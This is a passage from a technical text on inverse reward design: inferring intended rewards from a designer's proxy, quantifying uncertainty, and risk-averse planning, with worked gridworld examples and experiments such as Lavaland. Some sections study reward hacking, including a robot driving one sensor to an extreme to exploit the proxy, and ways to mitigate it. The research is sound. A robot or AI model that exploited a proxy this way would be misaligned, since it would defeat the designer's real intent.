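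Subtracting the logarithm of the normalizing integral from a trajectory's reward gives the log probability that a soft agent with reward $w_i$ would take that trajectory. The best trajectories dominate the integral, so the result is roughly the negative of the trajectory's regret, in which a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size.

This can reverse the robot's choice. In the earlier test map, one route has 4 steps and two lava cells, and the detour has 8 steps. Each step is worth −1, and lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. If lava is −10, the lava route scores 16 points less than the detour. If lava is +10, the detour scores 24 points less than the lava route. After subtracting the log-normaliser, the standard deviation is 7.5 for the lava route and 10.5 for the detour. A robot preparing for the worst candidate would cross the lava, because it counts missing out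 on +10 lava as a loss. This is partly the fault of the prior, which makes +10 lava as likely as −10 lava, but with the same prior the robot would have taken the detour under either of the other two reference points.

### Two sensors that always agreed

In the two-sensor experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, one sensor's readings for lava resembled its readings for the target, while the other's resembled its readings for grass. A simplified version with two numbers shows how the covariance reveals this mismatch.

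Let each sensor read 1 at a target and 0 elsewhere in training, and give the two weights independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the proxy fixes the sum of the weights at 2. The difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior variance, which is 2. The weights are then $w_1 = 1 + d/2$ and $w_2 = 1 - d/2$, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2},$$

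where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the readings.

| Readings | Average reward | Variance | Variance if the robot ignores the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The variance depends only on how much the sensors disagree. Using any training state as the reference gives the same numbers, because the sensors agree in all of them. As the last column shows, uncertainties for individual weights are not enough, because they make a real target look as doubtful as a state where the sensors disagree.

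Suppose that Alice's proxy puts the whole weight of 2 on the first sensor, and the robot finds a way to push that sensor to 10 while the second stays at 0. The proxy gives this state 20 points, against 2 for a real target. Under the posterior, the state's average reward is 10 with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the robot can tell that the proxy is unreliable there. But a wide spread is not evidence that a state is bad, and the posterior gives an 87% chance that this one really is better than the target.

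### Raw observations and classifier outputs

So far, lava has either had its own feature or obviously affected two sensors. In the harder experiments, the robot gets only 50 noisy readings per cell, but it can still notice lava if lava's readings differ from those of the training terrains in some new way.

If we ignore the noise, routes in training differ only in how much dirt, grass and target they contain, so the proxy is evidence only about the differences in reward between those terrains. Three terrains differ along at most two independent directions in the space of readings, so the weights keep their prior distribution along the other 48.

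The difference between the feature vectors of lava and dirt has one part along the training directions and another, of length $d$, perpendicular to them. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the perpendicular part adds $\sigma^2 d^2$ to the variance of lava's reward.

In the earlier colour example, $d$ was zero because the difference between lava and dirt equalled that between dirt and grass. If we add a thermometer that reads 1 on lava and 0 on everything in training, $d$ becomes 1. The robot's uncertainty about lava is then at least $\sigma$, even though no one has told it what lava is or how heat affects the reward.

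A classifier can remove this information if it has to label every cell, including lava, as dirt, grass or target. A lava cell labelled as target has the same features as a real target, so every candidate gives it the same reward as a real target, and the spread across candidates is just as narrow. Even occasional errors matter, because the robot seeks out targets. If the classifier mistakes one lava cell in 20 for a target, a map with 20 lava cells has a 64% chance of containing at least one false target.

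The proxy reward can use a classifier's output even if the candidate rewards do not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this, inferring rewards over the raw readings from a proxy that used classified terrain. It worked less well than using a proxy defined on the raw readings. The robot had to use a linear reward over the readings to explain behaviour planned on a classified map, which is a nonlinear function of those readings.

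### Other ways to measure the spread

Dividing the posterior variance by the prior variance shows how much of the uncertainty the training environment left unresolved. The ratio is 0.39 for grass and 1 for lava. In the two-sensor example, it is 0 when both sensors read 1, and it is 1 when they read 1 and −1. The ratio does not depend on the units of reward, which makes it useful for finding what the designer never tested. However, it ignores how much a feature can affect the reward, so a feature that could never change the reward by more than a hundredth of a point also has a ratio of 1 if it was missing from training.

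*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) used entropy instead. A person drove a simulated robot almost entirely on asphalt, past grass, in an area without mud. The robot considered four possible reward weights for each terrain, from −2 to 1. On a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all values equally likely), the entropy was almost zero for asphalt, 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud. Entropy therefore barely separated grass, which the driver had avoided, from mud, which the driver had never seen. Staying on asphalt is good evidence that asphalt is better than grass but weak evidence about how much better.

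The robot was supposed to give any terrain with an entropy of at least 0.99 the lowest weight, and every other terrain its average weight. Neither grass nor mud reached this threshold, so mud's weight of −0.687 was its average under the posterior. That average was negative largely because the range of allowed values extended further below zero than above it. At a threshold of 0.95, both terrains would have received −2. Entropy also ignores the size of the possible rewards, so three equally likely values have the same entropy whether they are −1, 0 and 1 or −100, 0 and 100.

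Variance, the ratio and entropy all describe the reward without asking whether it affects a decision. The robot can instead compute the probability that its chosen action is not the best one, by finding the best action under each sampled candidate. It can also compute how much it might lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, used the *value-at-risk* of the regret. If $Z$ is the regret of the robot's policy under a candidate drawn from the posterior, its value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is

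$$\nu_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The 95% bound is the smallest loss that the regret stays within with a probability of at least 95%. To estimate it, the robot draws candidate rewards, finds the best policy under each, and sorts the resulting regrets from smallest to largest. With 1,000 independent samples, the 950th regret is the natural estimate. Brown and Niekum's method would use the 961st, to be 95% confident that random sampling has not made the bound too low. The method also fixes the scale of the reward weights, because multiplying a reward by ten would multiply the regret by ten.

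The table applies these measures to three choices, the first two from Bajgar and colleagues. In the first, the robot chooses between an action worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and an action worth exactly 1. In the second, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, and the robot picks one arbitrarily. In the third, the robot chooses between the lava route and the detour by comparing their average rewards, and so plans to cross the lava.

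| Choice | Standard deviation of the difference in reward | Chance that the other option is better | Value-at-risk of the regret, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 7 against 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 or 3 against 2 or 3 | 0.42 | 9% | 1 |
| Lava route against detour | 16.3 | 33% | 16 |

The standard deviation is higher for the choice that is never in doubt than for the one that sometimes is. The other two measures correct this. Value-at-risk also captures the stakes, but it can change abruptly with the chosen level. In the middle row it would fall from 1 to 0 at the 90% level, because the chance of any regret is only 9%. For the same reason, a disaster with a probability of 4% doesn't affect the 95% figure.

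*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes value-at-risk separately for each state, as the regret of starting there. Bajgar and colleagues point out that this may flag the wrong place. A robot can start on safe ground and lose everything at a junction ten steps later, in which case the starting state has a high value-at-risk although its own action is fine. They define the *immediate regret* of the robot's policy $\pi$ in a state as

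$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$ onwards and $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$ is the Q-value of the robot's action. This places the loss at the junction.

Measures based on regret compare two policies under the same candidate reward, so they need no separate reference point. But they require the robot to plan for every sampled candidate in the test environment, whereas the variance formula needs only one matrix.

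### False alarms

A state's reward can be very uncertain without making the best action uncertain. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has only four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Both routes that could be best pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear. The robot may have no idea what the cherry or the pear is worth, but its choice of route depends only on the apple and the corn.

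Their solution is to measure the uncertainty about the difference between two plausible policies. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the expected feature totals of the policies, the variance of the difference in reward is

$$(f_1-f_2)^\top\,\Sigma\,(f_1-f_2).$$

This is the variance formula with the rival policy as the reference point. The cherry contributes equally to both totals, so it cancels out. The robot finds plausible policies by drawing rewards from the posterior and planning for each. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case in which every route from the right-hand side of a map crosses a blue cell. A method based on the entropy of actions keeps selecting the states beside blue cells, while one based on value-at-risk moves on to a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

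The entropy of a demonstrator's actions can cause false alarms even when the reward is known perfectly. Bajgar and colleagues describe a "jail" state that the agent cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so a noisy demonstrator chooses among them at random and the entropy stays at its maximum, even though the chance that some other action is *strictly* better is zero.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the map. If the robot later meets a junction with the cherry on one side and the corn on the other, its uncertainty about the cherry's weight will matter to its choice, so it makes sense to store the uncertainty about weights and recompute its effect on decisions in each new environment.

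### Misses

The opposite failure is more dangerous. If all the candidates agree about a state but are wrong, every measure described so far is close to zero. This happened in the colour example and in the *Active Inverse Reward Design* experiment that wrongly assumed a linear reward.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues that the problem arises because such methods infer which candidate reward might be correct without considering whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot also measure how well its candidates can explain what the person did.

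Alice's training map shows why this needs a separate check. Suppose she wrote a seventh proxy, with a waypoint that sends the robot on a 12-step loop clear of the grass. Perhaps she wanted to protect a flower bed that the robot has no feature for. Neither grass weight explains a loop that long. With beta at 1, a designer who minds grass would write this proxy about once in 1,200 times, and one who doesn't would write it about once in 10,000. Yet the posterior probability that she minds grass is still 0.892, with a standard deviation of 0.93, as before. The posterior depends on the candidates' likelihoods only through their ratio, so it can be the same whether they explain her choice well or badly.

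The robot can detect the trouble from the likelihoods. Alice's original proxy had a probability of 0.327 under the best candidate, but this one has a probability below 0.001. The comparison should account for the number of available proxies, because every proxy on a very long list has a low probability. One way to do this is to simulate designers for each candidate and measure how often they write a proxy at least as improbable.

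This check finds only errors that show up in training. In the colour example, the candidates explain Alice's behaviour on dirt and grass well, and their mistake about lava appears only when the robot encounters lava. In such cases, the robot has to rely on a separate test of whether its observations resemble those from training, or on a more flexible set of candidates.

### Testing the spread against known rewards

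A spread is *calibrated* if it matches the errors that actually occur. The earlier check with simulated designers tests calibration only when the robot's assumptions hold. A harder test has four steps:

1. Choose a true reward, sometimes from outside the robot's set of candidates.
2. Have a person, or a simulated designer, write a proxy for it in the training environment.
3. Compute the posterior and use it to predict rewards in held-out environments that contain new features, relative to a fixed reference point and on a common scale.
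4. Count how often the 90% intervals contain the true values, separately for familiar and unfamiliar states.

Lava cells need to be counted separately from dirt and grass cells because they made up only 5% of the test maps that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used. A method whose intervals were right for 95% of the dirt and grass cells and wrong for every lava cell would still score about 90% overall.

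For a feature missing from training, this tests the prior. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 gives a 90% interval from −8.2 to 8.2, which will always miss a true lava weight of −20. Published tests often avoid this difficulty. In the gridworlds where *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had well-calibrated intervals, the learner had the correct beta and used the same prior that generated the true rewards. Those results are good evidence about the approximation, but not about how well the prior would work with real people.

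An interval can also contain the true value just because it is very wide, so the experimenter should measure its width as well as how often it contains the true value. Brown and Niekum measured both in 200 random gridworlds with eight terrain types. A simple worst-case bound on the regret, which ignored how probable each reward was, never fell below the true regret but was much too high. The value-at-risk bounds were nearly as reliable and much closer to the true regret.

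The result depended on how much the robot trusted the demonstrator, which is set by beta. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, beta values from just above 1 to 10 gave reliable bounds, but a value of 50 often gave bounds below the true regret. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test with designers who are less careful than the robot assumes.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ran a test closer to the fourth step, with a robot that learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. After each demonstration, the test compared the robot's 95% bound with its actual worst placement error across 200 random arrangements. Averaged over 100 trials, the bound was above the actual error and tightened with more demonstrations.

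The number of held-out environments limits how much such a test can show. With 100 independent environments and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points through random variation. Extra lava cells on the same map add little information, because one weight determines the reward of all of them. To test the spread for unfamiliar terrain, the experimenter needs many different terrains that designers forgot, each with a reward that somebody has since worked out.

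## Planning with the posterior

Once the robot knows which states are doubtful, it still has to choose a route. Suppose Alice's robot has two routes to the target on a new map. Route C takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, while route D takes 7 steps over ordinary ground. Each step is worth −1. Given Alice's proxy, the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, so route C is worth −14, −4 or +6. Route D is worth −7 whatever the lava weight is.

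### Why the average leaves out the spread

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the obvious approach, maximising expected reward over the posterior, is the same as planning with the posterior mean, and so ignores the posterior's uncertainty about the reward.

The proof is short. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature totals that policy $\pi$ collects on the new map. If the true weights are $w$, the policy earns $w^\top\bar\phi(\pi)$ on average. Averaging again over the posterior, whose mean is $\mu$, gives

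$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w^\top\bar\phi(\pi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w[w]^\top\,\bar\phi(\pi) = \mu^\top\bar\phi(\pi).$$

The feature totals can be factored out of the average because the robot's behaviour does not depend on which candidate is correct. The equality holds for every policy, so the best policy under the posterior is also the best policy under $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ does not affect the choice. The result also holds for nonlinear rewards, because a reward of any form adds up over states, so the robot can average it state by state and plan with the averages.

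The mean lava weight is 0, so route C scores −4 and route D scores −7, and the robot takes C, which crosses the lava. It would do the same if lava were certain to be worth 0, or equally likely to be worth −1,000 or +1,000.

The proof no longer holds if the robot can learn about lava before it commits to a route, because its route can then depend on which candidate is correct. If Alice told it the lava weight, it would take D when lava is worth −10 and C otherwise. Its total would be −7, −4 or +6, an average of −1.67, which is 2.33 points better than crossing without knowing the weight. Her answer would not improve the total if the robot were already certain of the weight. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore has a reason to take the spread of possible weights into account when it can ask, but it needs a different rule to do so when it can't.

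### Rules that count the spread

Let $w_1, \dots, w_N$ be samples from the posterior. These are the main alternatives:

- The worst case over a trajectory scores each route by the sample that is least favourable to it:
$$\max_\xi\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi).$$
- The worst case at each step lets the least favourable sample change from one state to the next:
$$\max_\xi\; \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(s_t).$$
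- The mean minus a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation uses the variance formula for a trajectory:
$$\max_\xi\; \mu^\top\phi(\xi) - k\sqrt{\phi(\xi)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(\xi)}.$$
- *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return $X$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. At the 95% level, it averages the worst 5%. A definition that also works for a list of samples is
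$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma - X,\,0)\big]\Big),$$
where the best $\sigma$ marks the edge of the tail.

The table applies them to the two routes. It also includes the largest regret, for which lower is better.

| Rule | Route C | Route D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4 | −7 | C |
| Worst case, either version | −14 | −7 | D |
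| Mean minus one standard deviation | −12.2 | −7 | D |
| CVaR at the 95% level | −14 | −7 | D |
| Half mean, half CVaR | −9 | −7 | D |
| Largest regret | 7 | 13 | C |

A little caution is enough to change the robot's choice. Route C averages 3 points more than D and has a standard deviation of 8.16, so the robot switches to D when $k$ exceeds 3/8.16, or about 0.37. With CVaR, it switches at any level above 23%, far below the levels of 90% or more that are typical for risky applications.

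*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example with a posterior learned from demonstrations. An agent near the corner of a small grid could cut through a tile of unknown reward or go round it. Under the mean reward, cutting through had a Q-value of 8.0 and going round had a Q-value of 5.2. Under the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of cutting through fell to 2.7, and the agent went round.

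Each rule has its own weakness. The standard deviation penalty counts rewards above the mean as risk, as well as those below it. Suppose lava were equally likely to be worth 0 or +40. Route C would then be worth −4 or +36 and would beat route D under both candidates. But route C's mean is 16 and its standard deviation is 20, so with $k = 2$ it scores 16 − 2 × 20 = −24, and the robot takes D. The two worst-case rules and CVaR would rank C above D here.

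Planning for the worst case depends on a single extreme sample, so the result changes with the number of samples drawn. If the posterior over the lava weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the lowest of 10 samples is about −7.7 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −16. A robot with time to draw more samples would therefore be more cautious, even though its posterior is the same.

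Value-at-risk avoids this but, unlike CVaR, ignores disasters beyond its percentile. If lava had a 4% chance of being worth −1,000 and were otherwise worth 0, route C would have a value-at-risk of −4 at the 95% level and a CVaR of −804. Optimising a policy for value-at-risk is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Brown and Niekum suggested hill climbing, in which the robot tries small changes to its policy and keeps the one that most improves the bound.

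CVaR is easier to optimise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise a mixture of the mean and the tail:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X].$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and $\lambda = 0$ gives pure caution. With CVaR at the 95% level, Alice's robot would cross the lava only if $\lambda$ were above 0.7. The method uses the frequency of each state-action pair as a variable, which makes the problem a linear program. It solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, and it accepts samples from any distribution over rewards, including an IRD posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the objective to continuous states and actions.

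In one test, an agent had to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. Using 2,000 sampled reward functions and CVaR at the 99% level, the agent with $\lambda = 1$ never replaced any parts. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced them in the machine's oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before that. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly reduced average return but greatly improved CVaR.

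### One worst case for the route, or one for every step

The two worst-case rules agree about C and D because only one terrain is uncertain, but they can differ when several are. Suppose either moss or sand carries a penalty of 10 points per cell, but it is uncertain which. A route over one cell of each is certain to lose 10 points. The per-step rule counts a loss of 20, because it takes the moss penalty from one candidate and the sand penalty from the other.

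The per-step rule is therefore more conservative, and the total it gives a trajectory may not match the total under any single candidate reward function. It is also easier to compute, because the robot can assign each state its lowest sampled reward and then run an ordinary planner. The trajectory-wide rule gives no fixed reward for each state, so it requires a different method, such as linear programming.

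In a preliminary experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the worst case at each step with taking it over a whole route. This choice affected the results more than anything else they varied, and the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they used few posterior samples. A single sample must give every doubtful terrain a low reward to represent the worst case for a whole route, whereas the per-step rule can take the low values from different samples.

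Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Take ten samples and five unknown terrains, each of which is independently bad in a given sample with probability 1/3. A particular sample is bad for all five with probability $(1/3)^5$, or 1 in 243, so at least one of the ten is with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{243}\Big)^{10} \approx 4\%.$$

The chance that every terrain is bad in at least one sample is

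$$\Big(1 - \big(\tfrac{2}{3}\big)^{10}\Big)^{5} \approx 92\%.$$

This can't be the whole explanation, because a route that crosses only lava needs only one sample in which lava is bad. Another problem arises even then. Suppose one sample gives lava a penalty of 10 and the target a reward of 30, while the other gives lava no penalty and the target a reward of 5. Route C totals 16 or 1, and route D totals 23 or −2. The low-target sample is the worst case for both routes, and lava has no penalty in it, so the trajectory-wide rule picks C. The per-step rule combines the lava penalty of 10 with the target reward of 5, scores C at −9 and D at −2, and picks D. A suitable reference point, such as a training route that reaches the target, would also fix this case, because the target's reward would cancel.

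Brown and colleagues found the same effect with demonstrations. A demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red uncertain. When the agent maximised the CVaR of its total return, it still took a shortcut through a red cell, because some candidate rewards also penalised white cells and the longer route crossed more of them. When it maximised the CVaR of the difference between its return and the demonstrator's, with $\lambda = 0$, it avoided red completely.

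Regret is the most thorough way to remove rewards that the agent can't influence, and work on training supports using it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) study a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner of its maze. If mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, a mouse that just runs to the corner gets close to the best average reward. They prove that training that only approximately maximises average reward can then produce this mouse. Approximately minimising the largest regret over all mazes rules this out. Maximising the worst-case reward does not always help, because training may concentrate on a maze where every policy does badly.

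The proof assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes, but Alice's robot lacks one on lava. When the reward is unreliable, regret can encourage risk, as the log-normaliser did earlier. In the table, regret favours route C.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in *Lavaland*, a gridworld version of Alice's story in which the robot moves in four directions. The true reward was for reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The random map generator made neighbouring cells more likely to match, so terrain tended to form patches.

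They ran four versions:

| Version | What the robot observes | How the proxy arises |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Chosen at random |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training and disagree about lava | Chosen at random |
| Latent terrain, raw readings | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | A linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target |
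| Latent terrain, classifier | The same 50 numbers | Weights on the output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target |

In the last two versions, the designer intended the same rewards: +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The program drew each cell's 50 readings from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance depended on the cell's terrain. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist, so neither the regression nor the classifier had any examples of it.

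The experiment compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with one that inferred a posterior over the intended reward and planned for the worst case. The second robot approximated the posterior using either a normaliser estimated from sampled proxies or the maximum entropy normaliser over trajectories. The experiment measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

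With terrain indicators, the IRD robot avoided lava and went less often to cells that looked like a target to only one sensor. The results with raw readings were essentially the same, even though the robot's input had no label for lava. The classifier version was much harder for every method, including the literal robot, which drove to lava cells that the classifier had mistaken for targets. The paper plots the shares but doesn't give the numbers, and its discussion reports no advantage for either normaliser.

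The result on raw readings is the most impressive, since a real designer will rarely have a sensor for the thing they forgot. But the experiment only measures contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The paper does not report how often the cautious robot reached the target or how long its detours were. The preliminary comparison used to choose the planner also included the side-effect and reward-hacking features, which may make the results in those two versions look better than they should.

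### What avoiding mud cost

Ellis and colleagues did measure how much detours lengthened the path. After learning from demonstrations in an area without mud, their simulated robot had to reach a waypoint in three places with mud, with five runs in each. The baseline, maximum entropy IRL, gave mud a weight of zero because mud never appeared in training. It gave grass a weight of −0.304, so it treated mud as the better surface. The table gives the share of the journey spent on mud, followed by the average path length.

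| Test | Maximum entropy IRL | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Dirichlet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, 327 | 21%, 336 | 6%, 343 |
| 2 | 17%, 267 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 431 |
| 3 | 90%, 465 | 0%, 455 | 0%, 493 |

In the second test, the robot travelled over 60% further to avoid mud, but in the third, the uniform-prior robot avoided it on a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

These figures are weaker evidence for risk-averse planning than they appear. Because no terrain reached the entropy threshold, the robot planned with posterior means, and mud's mean was negative largely because of the range of allowed weights. The Dirichlet prior, which encoded a preference among the terrains, gave mud an even lower mean of −1.253. In the first test, it cut time on mud by more than two thirds compared with the uniform prior. The study mainly shows how much a sensible prior can improve the robot's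 behavior without a special rule for risk.

### Planning against every reward that fits the proxy

A robot can also plan for the worst case without computing a posterior. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy. They measure the correlation on the states and actions that occur under a *reference policy*, an existing policy that comes with the proxy. This policy has much the same role as Alice's training map, because the proxy is only known to be informative on those states and actions.

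Their formula has a fairly simple derivation. Scale the proxy $P$ and the true reward $R$ so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any true reward in the set then has the form

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U,$$

where $U$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let $L(s,a)$ be the number of times more often a new policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ than the reference policy does. The new policy's return is

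$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)\,U\big].$$

The worst $U$ is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, apart from any part of that change that the proxy accounts for. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the resulting return:

$$\min_R \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)^2\big].$$

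Dividing by the correlation $r$ gives an objective very similar to the mean minus $k$ standard deviations. The robot receives the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, weighted by $k = \sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. The weight is 0.48 when the correlation is 0.9 and 3.2 when it is 0.3. If the reference policy never visits lava, there is no limit on how bad lava could be.

The correlation ties the rewards of different states together, so they can't all be at their worst at once. The worst case is therefore closer to the trajectory-wide rule than to the per-step rule. It can still include absurd rewards, so Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set of linear rewards with nonnegative weights on known features.

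They compared both versions with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but does not optimise for the worst reward in the set. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed and the true reward counted commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political cost. The table gives returns on the scale where the reference policy scores 0.

| Task | Method | True return | Worst return over the full set |
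|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 |
| Traffic | Worst case, full set | 12.7 | −268 |
| Traffic | Worst case, linear rewards | 16.5 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | ORPO | −1.0 | −5.3 million |
| Pandemic | Worst case, full set | 1.3 | −63 |
| Pandemic | Worst case, linear rewards | 3.7 | −682,000 |

Caution reduced the true return by about a quarter in traffic. It increased it in the pandemic task, because ORPO had done worse than the reference policy there. Estimating $L$ more carefully accounted for some of the improvement in the worst case. ORPO with the same careful estimate had a worst return of −13,500 in traffic, so most of the gain there came from the new objective.

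The worst returns over the full set are all negative, which is a serious weakness because copying the reference policy would score exactly 0. The training procedure therefore had not found the policy with the best worst-case return. Over the linear set, the linear version had positive worst returns of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the set used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training. This is a known risk when the candidate set leaves out the true reward.

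The method's performance depends heavily on the value of $r$. On the original scale of the traffic task, the reference policy earned −1,004. Training with $r$ at 0.3 or 0.4 raised this to about −750 and −733, but 0.1 gave −1,428 and 0.8 gave −1,359, so both too much caution and too much trust did worse than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues chose the $r$ with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. For traffic, this was 0.3.

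### When the unknown thing is good

All these rules can make a robot avoid something unfamiliar that its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. If lava is actually worth +10, route C earns 6 points, which is 13 more than the cautious robot gets by choosing D. If lava is worth 0, D earns 3 points less than C, and if it is worth −10, D earns 7 points more. Since the three cases are equally likely, caution loses 3 points on average.

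How much this matters depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects a strange object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that won't clean new carpets is useless. Even a car can be too careful, for instance if it never merges onto a busy motorway. The parameter $\lambda$ lets a designer set the balance for each application, but no setting helps the robot determine whether the terrain is lava or gold.

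A cautious robot that never asks earns −7 here, while one that asks and learns the lava weight first earns −1.67 on average, so the answer is worth up to 5.33 points to the robot. However, the robot may have to act before anybody replies, and some actions can't be undone.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose that the robot keep its options open in the meantime. They define the *impact* of an action as the average amount by which it reduces what the robot could still achieve under each candidate reward, compared with doing nothing:

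$$\mathrm{Impact}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\; 0\big)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $Q_r$ is the Q-value under candidate $r$. Actions that improve the prospects of some candidate get no credit for it, so gains under one candidate can't cancel losses under another. The robot then takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Impact}(s,a),$$

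where $Q$ is the expected future reward and $\lambda$ now sets the weight on impact.

Suppose Alice's robot stands where routes C and D divide and can't turn back once it sets off. It can also wait, which takes one step. The middle columns of the table give the best total the robot can still reach under each lava weight.

| Action | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Impact | Score with $\lambda = 1$ |
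|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take C | −14 | −4 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| Take D | −7 | −7 | −7 | 4.67 | −11.67 |
| Wait | −8 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The mean lava weight is 0, so the expected future rewards are those in the column for lava at 0. For any $\lambda$ above 0.5, the robot waits. Route D, which every cautious rule in the earlier table chooses, has the highest impact because it gives up what the robot could gain if lava is worth +10.

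The penalty applies only when the robot picks its next action. Earlier methods subtracted it from the reward during planning, which discouraged any plan that contained a high-impact step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to start such plans and pause before the step that closes off an option.

They tested this in a small simulated kitchen. Flour could become pasta or dough, dough could become cake or toast, and no step could be undone. When one source of evidence suggested that the user wanted cake and another suggested toast, the agent should have made dough and stopped. Whether it did depended on the distribution over rewards. Their two methods for combining the evidence were the least likely to let toast outweigh cake, although the agent occasionally did nothing instead of making dough.

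In a harder case, one source valued cake at 3, the other valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. If both high values were mistakes, the user wanted pasta, and the agent should have saved the flour. It did so only when the distribution included this possibility. An option that matters only under a reward outside the candidate set does not affect the impact, so the agent may destroy it.

The rule also needs a harmless way to do nothing, which a car in moving traffic does not have. Alice's robot can wait safely, but it learns nothing about lava by waiting. If nobody answers, it makes the same comparison at the next step and waits again, losing another point each time.

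## Gathering more evidence: further proxies, questions and new environments

The waiting robot cannot learn anything about lava without more evidence from Alice, such as another proxy, an answer to a question, or a proxy for a map she has not seen. These all update the posterior through the same designer model but reduce different parts of the uncertainty.

### A separate proxy for each environment

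Designers usually tune a single reward function until it works in all the training environments at once, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead. If the designer writes proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ for environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$, the robot multiplies their likelihoods:

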